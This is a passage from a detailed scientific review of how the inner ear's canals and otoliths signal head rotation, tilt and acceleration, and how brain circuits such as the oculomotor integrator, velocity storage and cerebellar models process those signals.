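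David, Stoessel and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing morphology and function of the semicircular duct system*, stained the inner ears of a human, a squirrel monkey and a rhesus macaque, scanned them with X-rays, and calculated from the anatomy how the fluid and cupula in each would move. The average slow constants were 3.2 s for the human, 5.7 s for the squirrel monkey and 6.7 s for the macaque. They had chosen the stiffness of the cupula to reproduce nerve recordings from the squirrel monkey, so that animal's value does not test the method. The macaque's value is a better test, since recordings from its nerve give 7 s. For the human lateral canal they calculated 4.0 s, close to the 4.2 s that other researchers had inferred from eye movements. An earlier mechanical estimate for humans was about 10 s.

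Rabbitt and his collaborators observed the toadfish cupula directly by attaching fluorescent beads to it, displacing it suddenly and tracking the beads as it returned. The time constants ranged from 13 to 104 s, with an average of 36 s. Nerve firing usually returned to normal considerably sooner than the cupula did, so nerve recordings may make the cupula seem faster than it is.

| Slow time constant | Basis | Signal 5.7 s into a turn at 60°/s | Lower limit, cycles per second |
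|---|---|---|---|
| about 4 s | human value in Curthoys and colleagues | 14°/s | 0.040 |
| 5.7 s | squirrel-monkey nerve | 22°/s | 0.028 |
| 16–20 s | human estimate by Rabbitt | 42–45°/s | 0.008–0.010 |
| 36 s (range 13–104 s) | toadfish cupula, average | 51°/s | 0.004 |

David and colleagues relied on nerve fibres that adapt very little, which should bring the nerve's time constant closer to the cupula's. Showing that the two are equal would require recording both in the same animal, and the toadfish may be the only species in which anyone has done so. But a toadfish cupula may well differ in stiffness from a human one, even in a canal of similar size, and the cupula's time constant is very sensitive to anatomy. In the formula Rabbitt gives, doubling the cupula's stiffness halves the constant, and making the duct 10% narrower raises it by about 50%.

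The toadfish experiments are the best evidence of how a cupula moves. They give good reason not to treat 4 s or 5.7 s as a purely mechanical property, but they do not establish the human value. The choice of value matters a good deal for slow or prolonged turns but little for ordinary head movements, because every value in the table puts the lower limit far below one cycle per second.

One proposed explanation of motion sickness depends on the slow constant. Chico-Vázquez and colleagues calculate that the human cupula changes from following acceleration to following velocity at about 0.27 cycles per second. They note that motion sickness is worst at around 0.2 cycles per second and suggest that the cause may be a signal that matches neither quantity. However, a change at 0.27 cycles per second corresponds to a slow constant of about 0.6 s, shorter than any value in the table. Even if the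 shortest of those values is right, the cupula already follows velocity fairly well at the frequencies that make people sick.

### What the hair cells and nerve fibres add

The torsion-pendulum equation predicts one response for each canal, but the nerve fibres leaving a canal respond in widely different ways. In the toadfish, Rabbitt and his collaborators recorded from individual fibres while tracking the beads on the cupula. One fibre's firing rate rose and fell with the cupula's displacement, and its response was only slightly weaker in the inhibitory direction. Another fibre responded strongly when the cupula was suddenly displaced, but its response faded while the cupula was still bent.

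They also held the cupula in a displaced position for 60 seconds. One fibre kept firing at nearly the same rate throughout. Another adapted rapidly, and displacement in the opposite direction silenced it. Because the cupula could not return to rest during these tests, its elasticity cannot explain the fading. The differences between the fibres must arise in the hair cells, their synapses and the nerve fibres.

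The fibres that closely follow the cupula resemble regularly firing fibres in mammals, and they pass on the fluid's velocity signal with little change. The rapidly adapting fibres resemble irregularly firing fibres in mammals and emphasise changes in velocity. Mathematically, their adaptation is partway to differentiation, the reverse of integration. The brain therefore receives both the velocity signal and signals in which the nerve has partly reversed the fluid's integration.

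Fernandez and Goldberg's full description of the nerve signal has two time constants that the torsion pendulum lacks. One, of 80 s, describes slow adaptation, in which the nerve signal gradually fades during constant acceleration even though the fluid would keep the cupula bent throughout. The other, of 0.049 s, accounts for the nerve responding more strongly to oscillations above about 3 cycles per second than the cupula's displacement would predict.

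Early models contained errors because researchers confused the mechanics of the canals with the later stages of the response. They had inferred a fast constant of about a tenth of a second from people's eye movements and reports of turning, whereas Steer calculated 1/220 of a second. He concluded that the fluid responds at least ten times faster than those tests suggested, and that much of the delay came from nerve cells, muscles and processing in the brain.

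Human perception offers some evidence that the velocity signal reaches the brain largely intact. Soyka, Robuffo Giordano and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling direction discrimination thresholds for yaw rotations around an earth-vertical axis*, turned ten blindfolded people left or right in a motion simulator and asked them which way they had gone. The turns lasted 0.3, 1.4 or 6.7 seconds, and for each duration the acceleration followed one of three patterns. People needed a peak velocity of about 0.8 degrees per second to judge the shortest turns reliably and about 2 degrees per second for the longest. Among turns of equal duration, the pattern of acceleration made little difference to the peak velocity required. One would expect a leaky integrator to produce the higher threshold for long turns, because it loses part of a slow movement before the movement is complete.

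### How three canals give the direction of a turn

A single canal can give the same signal for a slow turn in its plane and a faster turn about a tilted axis. The canal is most sensitive to turns about an axis nearly perpendicular to its plane, and its response is proportional to the cosine of the angle between that axis and the axis of the turn. A turn at 60 degrees per second about an axis tilted by 60 degrees therefore gives the same signal as a turn at 30 degrees per second about the most sensitive axis. If the tilt is 90 degrees, the canal does not respond.

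Three canals remove the ambiguity. If their axes are perpendicular and their signals are 40, 40 and 20 degrees per second, the head is turning at

√(40² + 40² + 20²) = 60 degrees per second,

and the proportions of the three signals give the direction of the axis. Nothing in the ear has to calculate the three components, because the shape of the organ separates them. The canals also work in pairs across the head. The left anterior canal, for example, lies in nearly the same plane as the right posterior one, and a turn that increases the firing from one reduces the firing from the other.

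Muller objects to the textbook picture of the canals as three separate, perpendicular circuits. The canals are joined, so fluid can pass from one into another, and in many species they are not perpendicular. Rabbitt accepts the connections and includes them in a three-dimensional version of the model. He reports that the directions of maximum response are nevertheless nearly perpendicular in every species studied, even where the canals have complicated shapes. The axes need not be exactly perpendicular, since any three that do not lie in one plane are enough to determine a rotation. But the further they are from perpendicular, the more the signals overlap, and the more work the brain must do to separate them.

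### What the canals match and what they lack

In the middle range of frequencies, the canals structurally match the rotation of the head, in the sense defined in the first section. The mapping multiplies the head's velocity by 0.005 s to give the fluid's displacement. Suppose the head speeds up by 30 degrees per second. We can multiply the new velocity by 0.005 s, or multiply the old velocity by 0.005 s and then let the fluid respond to the acceleration. Both give 0.15 degrees more displacement than before. The match also includes direction, because the three canals together preserve the axis of the turn. It fails during a long turn, because the fluid returns to its resting position while the head is still turning.

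Evolution seems to have adjusted the canals closely to this task. Squires observes that mammals from mice to whales have canals of nearly the same size, although the animals' masses differ by a factor of about ten million. He looked for the dimensions that would make a canal most sensitive within three limits: the random thermal motion of the cupula must not trigger the hair cells, the velocity signal must take at least a second to decay, and fast turns must not overstretch the cupula. The best dimensions were within about a factor of three of those found in animals. He chose some of the limits rather arbitrarily, but changing them has little effect on the result.

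The canals match the physics of rotation but not the body that is rotating. The fluid responds in the same way whether a dancer decides to turn or someone else spins the chair. It contains no information about the command to the neck muscles and cannot respond before the head moves, so the canals make no predictions. They also cannot run offline. The brain can change the sensitivity of the hair cells through nerve fibres that run to the ear, but it cannot make the fluid move as if the head were turning when it is not. A later section covers whether this kind of match is enough to make hardware a model.

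The canals also cannot correct their own errors. The false signal after a long turn lasts until the cupula has straightened, even if the person can see that the room is still. False signals also arise when small crystals of calcium carbonate come loose from the utricle, as they sometimes do, and drift into a canal, where they cause brief attacks of vertigo when the head changes position. Alcohol may make the cupula temporarily lighter than the fluid around it, so that gravity bends it while the head is still. The hair cells respond to the bending whatever its cause, so detecting the error requires information from outside the canals, such as the view of a stationary room.

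## The reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns

The most direct use of the canals' velocity signal is to steady the eyes. When the head turns right at 60 degrees per second, the vestibulo-ocular reflex turns the eyes left in their sockets at about the same speed, so the image of the room stays still on the retina. The gain of the reflex, which is the ratio of eye velocity to head velocity, should be close to 1 for a distant scene.

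### Three neurons and no immediate feedback

The shortest path from the ear to an eye muscle has three neurons, as *Supranuclear eye movements and nystagmus in children* describes. When the head turns right, fibres from the right lateral canal fire faster. They excite cells in the vestibular nuclei, clusters of neurons on the same side of the brainstem. Those cells excite motor neurons on the left side, which make the outer muscle of the left eye contract, and a relay passes the command to the inner muscle of the right eye. Other connections inhibit the opposing muscles.

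In *Head Movements Evoked in Alert Rhesus Monkey by Vestibular Prosthesis Stimulation*, researchers electrically stimulated the vestibular nerve of two monkeys. The eyes began to move after 5.8 milliseconds in one animal and 10.3 in the other, while the heads took 35 and 42 milliseconds. According to the neuroscientist Cullen in *The neuroscience of balance*, visual responses take about 100 milliseconds. If the head turned at 60 degrees per second, the image would slip by 6 degrees before a purely visual reflex began to move the eyes. With a delay of 6 milliseconds, it would slip by about a third of a degree.

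The reflex is feedforward control. The canals measure the rotation of the skull, which eye movements do not change. If the head turns at 60 degrees per second and the gain is 0.9, the eyes turn at 54 degrees per second and the image slips at 6, but the canal signal is the same as if the eyes had moved correctly. The error shows up only on the retina. A separate visual reflex then helps to cancel the slip, but *Tutorial Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Robotic Manipulation for Space Debris Salvage* gives its delay as 80 to 100 milliseconds, and a quick head turn may be half over by then. Like the slope rule in the cruise control, the reflex is fast, but its accuracy depends on the numbers built into it.

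### What the eye muscles need to receive

One of those numbers is the gain, and another describes the eye, which is the plant here. The tissue around the eye resists movement through viscous drag, and its elasticity pulls the eye back towards the centre.

David Robinson, an electrical engineer, worked out how the brain holds the eyes in position by studying saccades, the rapid jumps of the eyes from one target to another. *Two Electrical Engineers, One Problem, and Evolution Produced the Same Solution* recounts how he measured the tension in the eye muscles and found a short burst of high tension followed by a lower, steady one. The burst moves the eye and the steady tension holds it there. Physiologists knew which neurons produced the burst, but not where the steady signal came from. Robinson proposed that a group of neurons adds up the velocity signal over time to get a position signal.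 Most modellers adopted this "neural integrator" before anyone had physiological evidence of it.

The reflex faces the same problem, because the canals supply a velocity signal and no position signal. In the simplest description of the eye,

T × (rate of change of E) = u − E,

where E is the angle of the eye from the centre, u is the command, measured by the angle at which it would eventually hold the eye, and T is the eye's time constant. *The Cerebellar Nodulus/Uvula Integrates Otolith Signals for the Translational Vestibulo-Ocular Reflex* compares models that set T at 0.26 to 0.28 s. Rearranging the equation gives the command needed for any wanted movement. If w is the wanted eye velocity and the eye starts at the centre,

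u = T × w + (running total of w).

The first term is a velocity signal and the second is its integral, a position signal. Their sum is the exact inverse of the eye's equation, so sending this command to the eye produces the desired velocity.

Suppose the head turns at 60 degrees per second for half a second, so that the eyes should end up 30 degrees from the centre, and let T be 0.27 s. The velocity term is 16 degrees during the turn and zero afterwards. The position term climbs to 30 degrees and stays there. Neither is enough by itself:

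| Command | Eye position when the head stops | One second later |
|---|---|---|
| velocity signal only | 14° | 0.3° |
| position signal only | 16° | 29.7° |
| both | 30° | 30° |

With only a velocity signal, the eye falls short and springs back, and with only a position signal, it lags behind and is still drifting after the head has stopped. The sum of the two signals is only an approximate inverse, because real eyes are more complicated than this equation. Robinson's own saccade model treated the eye as a second-order system, according to *A How-to-Model Guide for Neuroscience*.

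### When the integrator leaks

A single neuron is a poor integrator. *A geometric method for eigenvalue problems with low-rank perturbations* notes that its response to a brief input fades with a time constant of about 5 milliseconds, whereas the whole integrator usually has a time constant of about 20 seconds. Neurons can hold a signal for longer by exciting one another. In the simplest such network, if a fraction f of the activity returns as input, the time constant becomes 5 ms / (1 − f). Reaching 20 seconds requires f = 0.99975. If f falls by a tenth of one per cent, the time constant drops to 4 seconds. If f exceeds 1, the activity grows without limit and drives the eye away from its target.

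Something must therefore keep the network tuned. *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks* points out that earlier theories relied on the slip of the image on the retina, although that signal does not reach the integrator directly. It instead seeks a learning rule that uses the velocity commands the integrator does receive.

If the integrator fails, the eye cannot stay away from the centre. An eye held at 30 degrees by a healthy integrator drifts back at only 1.5 degrees per second, even in the dark. If the integrator's time constant is 1 second, the drift starts at about 30 degrees per second. With no integrator at all, the eye's elasticity brings it nearly to the centre within a second. A quick movement then returns the eye to its target and the drift begins again, a pattern called gaze-evoked nystagmus. Bertolini, Ramat and colleagues (2012) found it in 10 of the 14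 patients with degeneration of the cerebellum they examined in *Is Vestibular Self-Motion Perception Controlled by the Velocity Storage?* The usual explanation is that a healthy cerebellum compensates for the integrator's leak.

*Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* discusses experiments in which drugs silenced the integrator on only one side of the brain. The animals could still hold their gaze, but only in the half of the eyes' range opposite the silenced side.

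### Is a fixed inverse an inverse model?

According to *The Macaque Cerebellar Flocculus Outputs a Forward Model of Eye Movement*, neuroscientists widely accept that brains contain inverse models, because a brain must somehow convert wanted movements into commands. That reason isn't enough, since a thermostat converts a wanted temperature into commands to a heater without an inverse model.

The eye circuit has a better claim to being an internal model, because its accuracy depends on a match with the eye. Suppose the tissue around the eye changed so that T rose to 0.4 s, while the circuit still sent a command suited to 0.27 s. At the end of the same half-second turn, the eye would be nearly 6 degrees short of its target, and it would drift the rest of the way after the head had stopped. The direction of the drift would show whether the circuit was set for too short or too long a T.

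Whether a proportional-plus-integral circuit contains an inverse model depends on its place in the loop as well as its internal structure. The cruise control used the same arithmetic as the reflex, adding a multiple of a signal to the signal's running total. That arithmetic would not count as a model there, because the signal was the error in speed and the same two gains could bring very different cars to the set speed. In the reflex, the signal is head velocity, and no immediate feedback makes up for a poor match between the circuit and the eye.

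The circuit could also produce the same command with a forward model. Let it send a copy of its command through a group of neurons that respond just as the eye does, and let it add their output, Ê, to the velocity signal. Then

u = T × w + Ê and T × (rate of change of Ê) = u − Ê.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives (rate of change of Ê) = w, so Ê is the running total that the circuit needs. A loop through an imitation eye is thus a neural integrator whose output estimates where the eye is pointing. *Hybrid model of the context dependent vestibulo-ocular reflex* similarly describes brainstem centres as combining canal signals with efference copies that represent the orientation of the eyes. An experimenter cannot distinguish this design from a plain integrator with a separate velocity path by eye movements alone, because both designs send the eye the same commands. To tell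 them apart, the experimenter would have to find out how the neurons are connected.

An inverse model also need not be a single piece of tissue. *Box-and-arrow explanations need not be more abstract than neuroscientific mechanism descriptions* discusses an explanation of a related reflex, in which the eyes follow a moving scene. In that explanation, the box labelled "inverse model" corresponds to one region of the cerebellum and several other parts. In the vestibulo-ocular reflex, the velocity path and the integrator can fail separately, and each failure impairs eye movements differently. The circuit satisfies the first section's definition of a predictive component, which includes parts that invert the plant. But it does not show offline use, since it needs only to convert the present head movement into a present command.

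### Why the eyes keep moving after the cupula has returned

During a long turn in the dark, the eyes drift against the turn, flick back and drift again. The reflex produces the slow drifts, which last longer than the canals' mechanics would suggest. Curthoys and colleagues estimate a time constant of about 15 to 30 seconds for the eye movements, compared with 4 seconds for the cupula. Twelve seconds into a turn at 60 degrees per second, a signal with a time constant of 4 seconds has fallen to 3 degrees per second, while one with a time constant of 20 seconds is still at 33.

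Theodore Raphan and Bernard Cohen explained the difference with a second, indirect pathway that stores the velocity signal. It is a leaky integrator, separate from the one that holds the eyes in position. In its simplest form,

rate of change of stored signal = a × canal signal − stored signal / L,

and the eyes receive the sum of the canal signal and the stored signal. If the canal's time constant is 4 seconds, L is 16 seconds and a is 1/4 − 1/16 = 0.19 per second, the sum decays with a single time constant of 16 seconds.

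If the human cupula took 16 to 20 seconds to return, as Rabbitt believes, much of the discrepancy in people would disappear. But other evidence for storage does not depend on the cupula. When a stationary monkey watches moving stripes, its eyes follow them, and the slow eye movements continue for some time after the lights go out. *The utility of artificial vestibular stimulation in decoding the pathophysiology* reports that cutting the fibres that connect the left and right vestibular nuclei eliminates the prolonged responses but leaves the fast reflex intact.

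Storing visual motion helps after a long turn in the light, because the stored signal largely cancels the canals' false signal of turning backwards.

### Prolonging a signal or estimating head velocity

On Raphan and Cohen's account, storage is a circuit that prolongs a signal. Laurens and Angelaki (2017), in *A unified internal model theory to resolve the paradox*, treat it as part of a state estimator. They use a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts what the sensors should report and corrects its estimates when the readings differ, giving more weight to more reliable sources. The filter assumes that the canal signal, V, equals head velocity minus an error, C, that builds up as the cupula relaxes. It cannot measure C, so it keeps an estimate, Ĉ, and adds it back to the canal signal. For someone whom a chair turns upright in the dark, their published numbers reduce to

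rate of change of Ĉ = 0.19 V − 0.06 Ĉ

estimated head velocity = 0.94 (V + Ĉ).

Since 0.06 is about 1/17, this is almost exactly the leaky integrator above. Laurens (2022) states the equivalence explicitly in *The otolith vermis*. Even the simple integrator partly inverts the canal, because its charging and leak rates must add up to 1/4, the decay rate of the canal signal, for the result to be a single slow decay. Raphan and Cohen wrote that storage "gives a more faithful representation of head velocity" than the cupula does in slow movements.

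The accounts differ over where the 16 seconds come from. For the leaky integrator, it is a property of the circuit that physiologists measure. In the Kalman filter, it follows from how fast unexpected head movements usually are and how noisy the canals are. Laurens and Angelaki set the typical spread of head velocities at 40 degrees per second and the noise at 10. Solving their equations then gives

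storage time constant = 4 × √(1 + (40 / 10)²) = 16.5 s.

Doubling the noise shortens the time constant to 8.9 s. A longer time constant would preserve more of a real rotation but also accumulate more noise. This could explain why the time constant is shorter in older people, whose canal signals are probably noisier. *Measuring Vestibular Contributions to Age-Related Balance Impairment* credits this explanation to Karmali. But the figures of 40 and 10 are assumptions taken from earlier models, so the agreement with measured time constants is weaker support than it looks.

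Figure skaters show how flexible the estimation account can be. They experience unusually fast rotations, so earlier models of this kind predicted that they would have a longer time constant, but theirs is shorter. Laurens and Angelaki reply that only unexpected rotations should matter, and that these probably become rarer with training. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after the finding, and they infer the drop in unexpected rotations from the skaters' training.

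Voluntary turning is a better test. The Kalman filter also receives motor commands, so it predicts that people who turn themselves will not feel that they are turning backwards when they stop. In experiments that Laurens and Angelaki cite, the response during voluntary turning levelled off at about 10 degrees per second instead of dying away, and the after-effect was smaller by a similar amount. The after-effect therefore shrank, as the filter predicts, but did not disappear. A leaky integrator could produce a similar result if it also received signals from the moving limbs, which Curthoys and colleagues list among its inputs.

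Yakushin, Raphan and Cohen (2017), in *Coding of Velocity Storage in the Vestibular Nuclei*, reject the estimation account, partly because its proponents have not tied it to particular neurons. They recorded from the vestibular nuclei of three monkeys and found neurons whose firing declined with the time constant of storage, even when the animals were drowsy. They conclude that these neurons are the main components of the storage mechanism. Laurens nevertheless wrote five years later that the neural basis of storage was unknown. The recordings favour a real circuit over a purely mathematical device, but they don't rule out an estimator, because the two accounts predict nearly the same signals in these tests. Yakushin and colleagues' other objections concern the estimation of gravity, which the next section covers.

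### Patients with cerebellar degeneration

If storage estimates head velocity for general use, it should affect what people feel as well as how their eyes move. Bertolini and colleagues tested this in their 14 patients and 12 healthy people of similar age. A chair turned each person in the dark at 90 degrees per second for 90 seconds and then stopped. The researchers then recorded the person's eye movements while the person spun a lever to show how fast they felt they were turning.

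In upright patients, the storage time constant averaged 14.6 s for the eyes and 14.4 s for perception, and the correlation between the two across patients was 0.95. For turns in the pitch plane, which the patients made lying on their side, the correlation was 0.93. A model with one storage time constant for both eyes and perception fitted the data about as well as a model that allowed them to differ. But perception relied about twice as heavily on the stored signal in both groups, so the felt rotation stayed level for a while before it faded.

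The results suggest that one stored signal serves both the eyes and perception, though the correlation may be somewhat inflated because the analysis also assumed the same canal time constant for both. The results do not establish whether the signal is an estimate, since a simple integrator could also have two outputs.

The effect of the cerebellar damage is less clear. The time constants of patients and healthy people did not differ significantly, but an earlier study by Bronstein and colleagues found shorter responses in similar patients. Bertolini and colleagues suggest that the disease may have affected different parts of the cerebellum in the two studies' patients. Three of their own patients had time constants for pitch more than twice the healthy average, and also had marked motion sickness. The cerebellum seems to adjust storage, but storage can persist despite considerable cerebellar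 damage.

### Magnifying lenses, reversing prisms and the gain

The fast reflex is adjustable too. *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception* reports that wearing magnifying lenses gradually raises its gain. Prisms that swap left and right weaken the reflex and can eventually reverse it. The optics determine how much the gain would have to change to keep the image still:

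| Worn on the head | Slip at a gain of 1, head turning at 60°/s | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0°/s | 1 |
| lenses that magnify twofold | 60°/s | 2 |
| left-right reversing prisms | 120°/s | −1 |

The cerebellum is central to this adjustment. In the usual account, nerve fibres carry signals about retinal slip to a part of the cerebellum called the flocculus and change the strength of connections there. The reflex has no immediate feedback, but this learning acts as slow feedback on its gain.

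A simple rule that contains no description of lenses or prisms would be enough. After each turn, the brain would change the gain in proportion to the slip multiplied by the head velocity, in the direction that reduces the slip. The gain would then move towards the value at which the slip is zero, which is 2 with the magnifying lenses and −1 with the prisms. Like Kennaway's controller, the rule needs only the correct sign, which is whether more eye movement will increase or reduce the slip. The prisms do not change that sign, because they sit between the eye and the world and do not alter how the eye's own movement shifts the image across the retina.

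After adaptation, the gain carries the information that the world now moves twice as fast. That information would be wrong if someone took the lenses off. At a gain of 2, every turn at 60 degrees per second would then make the image slip at 60 degrees per second in the other direction. But the gain also depends on things other than the optics. *Low Gain Values of the Vestibulo-Ocular Reflex Can Optimize Retinal Image Slip* argues that a gain below 1 can be best when the signals are noisy. For example, if random errors in eye velocity average 30% of the commanded velocity, the gain that minimises the mean squared slip is 1 / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.92. This is the best available setting for the reflex, even though it would be false as a belief about how the scene moves.

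When the brain changes the gain, it is therefore learning one parameter of an existing inverse model, and that parameter combines facts about the optics with a compromise over noise. Adjusting the overall gain is not enough to learn the eye's dynamics, because if the eye's time constant changed, the brain would have to change the balance between the velocity and position signals.

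## Telling tilt from acceleration: where the inner ear is not enough

The semicircular canals respond to rotation but not to gravity. Each ear also has two otolith organs, the utricle and the saccule, which do respond to gravity. Each contains a bed of hair cells beneath a layer of small calcium carbonate crystals. When the head tilts, the crystals slide slightly downhill and bend the hairs.

The crystals also lag behind when the head speeds up in a straight line, which bends the hairs in the same way. If the head tips back by 10 degrees, gravity pulls the crystals towards the back of the head with a strength of 9.8 × sin 10° = 1.7 m/s². If the head stays level and accelerates forward at 1.7 m/s², the crystals press backwards just as hard. With G for gravity, A for the acceleration of the head and F for the force per unit mass that the otoliths measure,

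F = G − A.

Each of these has a size and a direction and so takes three numbers to describe. The brain needs six numbers, but the otoliths supply only three. By Einstein's equivalence principle, no accelerometer can tell gravity from acceleration on its own. In the example, the level acceleration raises the total force by about 1.5% and the tilt does not, but a slight upward movement would raise it too.

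*Coding strategies in the otolith system* reports that, in monkeys, otolith nerve fibres that fire irregularly carry more information about straight-line movement than those that fire regularly. The regular fibres are better at distinguishing fixed head positions. This difference may help the brain separate slow changes from fast ones, but a quick tilt can still produce the same signal as a quick push in both kinds of fibre.

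### Keeping track of gravity with the canals

The canals can resolve the ambiguity because a tilt is a rotation and a straight-line acceleration is not. Laurens and Angelaki (2011), in *The functional significance of velocity storage and its dependence on gravity*, describe a calculation that keeps a running estimate of gravity relative to the head. In small steps of time, it goes like this:

1. Rotate the old estimate by the head rotation the canals have just measured, in the opposite direction. If the head pitches back by 2 degrees, "down" moves 2 degrees towards the back of the head.
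2. Move the estimate a small part of the way towards the otolith signal.
3. Subtract the otolith signal from the estimate. The remainder is the acceleration of the head.

As equations, with Ω for the measured rotation and τ for the time constant of the pull towards the otolith signal,

rate of change of G = G × Ω + (F − G) / τ

A = G − F.

Here G and A are the brain's estimates, and × is the cross product, which makes the effect of a rotation depend on the head's current orientation. Someone who stands upright and turns about the long axis of the body at 60 degrees per second does not tilt, so the product is zero. If the same person lies on one side and rolls over at the same speed, the canals give the same signal, but the direction of gravity relative to the head changes at 60 degrees per second.

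Without the correction from the otoliths, a canal signal that was wrong by 1 degree per second would put the tilt estimate out by 60 degrees after a minute. If the correction has a time constant of 2 seconds, the error levels off at 2 degrees.

Laurens and Angelaki argue that such corrections matter in daily life, and give the example of someone who sits up in bed in one second. If the canals have a time constant of 4 seconds, their signal adds up to about 80 degrees by the time the person is upright. The canals then falsely signal a backward turn that cancels all 80 degrees, so an estimate from the canals alone would return to lying down. A pull with a time constant of 2 seconds would still briefly leave an error of roughly 20 degrees. Their model therefore adds another correction that uses the mismatch between estimated gravity and the otolith signal to reduce the false rotation in velocity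 storage.

### Why accelerating forward feels like pitching up

The pull has a cost, because a long acceleration gradually turns into a tilt. Suppose an aircraft accelerates along a level runway at 3 m/s², in darkness. The canals measure no rotation. The otolith signal, however, is 17 degrees away from the vertical, in the direction it would have if the nose had pitched up. With a time constant of 2 seconds, chosen here for illustration, the rule gives:

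| Time since the acceleration began | Estimated pitch, nose up | Estimated forward acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0° | 3.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 7° | 1.8 m/s² |
| 2 s | 11° | 1.1 m/s² |
| 5 s | 16° | 0.2 m/s² |

If the nose had really risen by 17 degrees, the canals would have measured the rotation and the estimate would have turned with the head, leaving no difference to count as acceleration. When the aircraft stops accelerating, the error reverses. The otolith signal returns to the vertical at once, but the estimate takes a few seconds to follow, and the difference registers as a false deceleration.

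This is the somatogravic illusion, and it kills pilots. Carriot, Mackrous and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation* that a pilot who feels the nose rising may push it down, which makes the aircraft accelerate more and strengthens the illusion. They cite simulator work in which pilots flew better with repeated exposure but still failed to recognise the illusion.

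Laurens and Angelaki interpret the pull as an assumption about how animals move. Accelerations lasting many seconds are rare on foot, so a lasting mismatch between the estimate and the otolith signal is more likely to come from an error in the estimate. This assumption is reasonable for a monkey or a person walking, but dangerous for a pilot during a catapult launch.

### False accelerations in people and monkeys

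The illusion at takeoff does not show that the brain uses the canals in this way, because an older hypothesis, frequency segregation, also predicts it. According to that hypothesis, the brain simply treats slow changes in the otolith signal as tilt and fast ones as acceleration. The update rule does the same thing when the canals measure no rotation.

Their predictions differ for quick tilts, which a filter would misclassify as acceleration, and for false signals from the canals. If the brain combines the signals as the rule describes, a false rotation signal should produce a false estimate of tilt. The otoliths do not register that tilt, so the subtraction should yield an acceleration that is not happening.

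In a 1999 experiment, researchers created this conflict by turning people at a constant speed about a vertical axis, stopping them and then tilting them. The canals went on signalling rotation, now about a tilted axis, although the head was still. The participants' eye movements included a component that would have compensated for a straight-line acceleration. Laurens counts this among the historically important results in favour of an internal model, and a filter that ignores the canals cannot explain it.

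*Purkinje Cells in Posterior Cerebellar Vermis Encode Motion* (Yakusheva, Shaikh and colleagues, 2007) reports that some neurons in the monkey cerebellum respond differently to tilt and acceleration. The recordings came from the nodulus and uvula, two neighbouring lobes on the midline of the cerebellum. Purkinje cells are the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, and many of those in the nodulus and uvula respond strongly when the animal moves in a straight line and weakly when it tilts, even if the otolith signal is identical.

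Some of the same researchers had already tested where the distinction comes from by recording from neurons in monkeys before and after inactivating the canals. Inactivation nearly abolished the gravity component of the neurons' responses. A 10-degree tilt adds 1.7 m/s² to the otolith signal, and subtracting a canal-based estimate of gravity normally cancels it. Without the canals, nothing cancels it, so the neuron responds as it would to a real acceleration.

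Without canal signals, neurons that normally respond to tilt start to behave like those that respond to acceleration, whereas a pilot with no useful canal signal feels less acceleration and more tilt. Carriot and Mackrous's 2026 review describes this as a paradox, but the update rule predicts both effects if the neurons were tested with fairly quick movements. With no canal signal and a time constant of 2 seconds, the rule attributes about 99% of an oscillation at half a cycle per second to acceleration, but eventually attributes all of a sustained force to tilt.

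In *Computation of linear acceleration through an internal model in the macaque cerebellum* (2013), Laurens, Meng and Angelaki repeated the test of false accelerations while recording from single neurons. They turned three monkeys steadily about a vertical axis until the canal signals had faded, then pitched them forwards and backwards. When the head pitches forwards during a steady turn, part of the rotation falls in the plane of the canals that sense sideways tilting. Those canals respond to the change, although the head has not tilted sideways.

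For a turn at 45 degrees per second, adding up the false canal signal would give a sideways tilt of about 50 degrees and an acceleration of more than 7.5 m/s². The pull towards the otolith signal should reduce the acceleration to about 1 m/s². Neurons that normally responded to acceleration responded as much as they would to a real acceleration of 1.4 m/s² in their preferred direction and 0.8 m/s² in the other. The more sensitive a cell was to real acceleration, the more strongly it responded to the false one. The responses reversed when the monkey turned the other way, and the same pitching movements had no such effect without the turn.

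The agreement is impressive because the model had little freedom to fit the neurons. Four of its five parameters came from each animal's eye movements, and Laurens and colleagues set the fifth, the time constant of the pull, to 0.5 s. The fit was worse at higher speed. In the model, turning at 120 instead of 45 degrees per second raises the false acceleration from 0.9 to 2.1 m/s², but the neural signal rose only from 1.2 to 1.8. Responses in the non-preferred direction were also too weak to be significant in two of the three animals. Even so, the model fits better than a filter acting on the otolith signal alone, which predicts no response.

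### An acceleration signal or a prediction error?

Laurens reports that of 229 Purkinje cells in the nodulus and uvula, 81 responded selectively to straight-line movement and 71 to tilt. The tilt cells signal how fast the direction of gravity changes relative to the head, an intermediate step in calculating tilt and acceleration separately. He and his colleagues established this by comparing ordinary sideways tilting with steady rotation about a tilted axis. Both movements make the head's sideways tilt vary in the same way but stimulate the canals differently, and the cells responded similarly to both.

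Laurens then proposed that the cells selective for straight-line movement carry a prediction error, a more specific signal than acceleration. In his theory, the nodulus and uvula contain a forward model of the otoliths, which receives efference copies of head-movement commands and predicts the otoliths' signal. The model sends out the difference between the predicted and actual signals, and the rest of the brain uses this error to correct its estimates of movement, tilt and rotation.

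Laurens points out that when someone pushes an animal, an acceleration signal and a prediction error are practically the same. The animal could not have predicted the push, so all the acceleration is an error. Earlier recordings from the nodulus and uvula of monkeys had used only movements of this kind. The two signals differ when the animal moves voluntarily. If a monkey thrusts its own head forward at 1 m/s², an acceleration signal should be 1 m/s² and a prediction error should be close to zero. If an experimenter also pushes the whole animal forward at 0.5 m/s², the acceleration signal should be 1.5 m/s² and the prediction error 0.5 m/s².

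### Purkinje cells during voluntary movement

Mildren and Cullen (2026), in *Ground-truth encoding of self-motion in the primate cerebellar nodulus and uvula*, carried out this test in two rhesus monkeys. Each monkey sat in a chair on a motorised sled, with its head attached to a smaller sled that moved almost without friction. For a reward, the monkey slid its head forwards or backwards on its body. In other trials, the experimenters moved the head along the same path. They also moved the whole animal. In a further condition, they moved the body beneath a stationary head, which stimulates the neck but not the inner ear.

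They recorded from Purkinje cells that responded to vestibular stimulation and not to eye movements. The main comparisons were these:

| Comparison | Cells | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| voluntary and imposed straight-line movement | 95 | average sensitivity of 19.8 impulses per second for each m/s² in both |
| voluntary and imposed movement at the same time | 52 | no significant difference in sensitivity to the two parts |
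| command to move, with the head blocked | 60 | no change in firing when the effort began |
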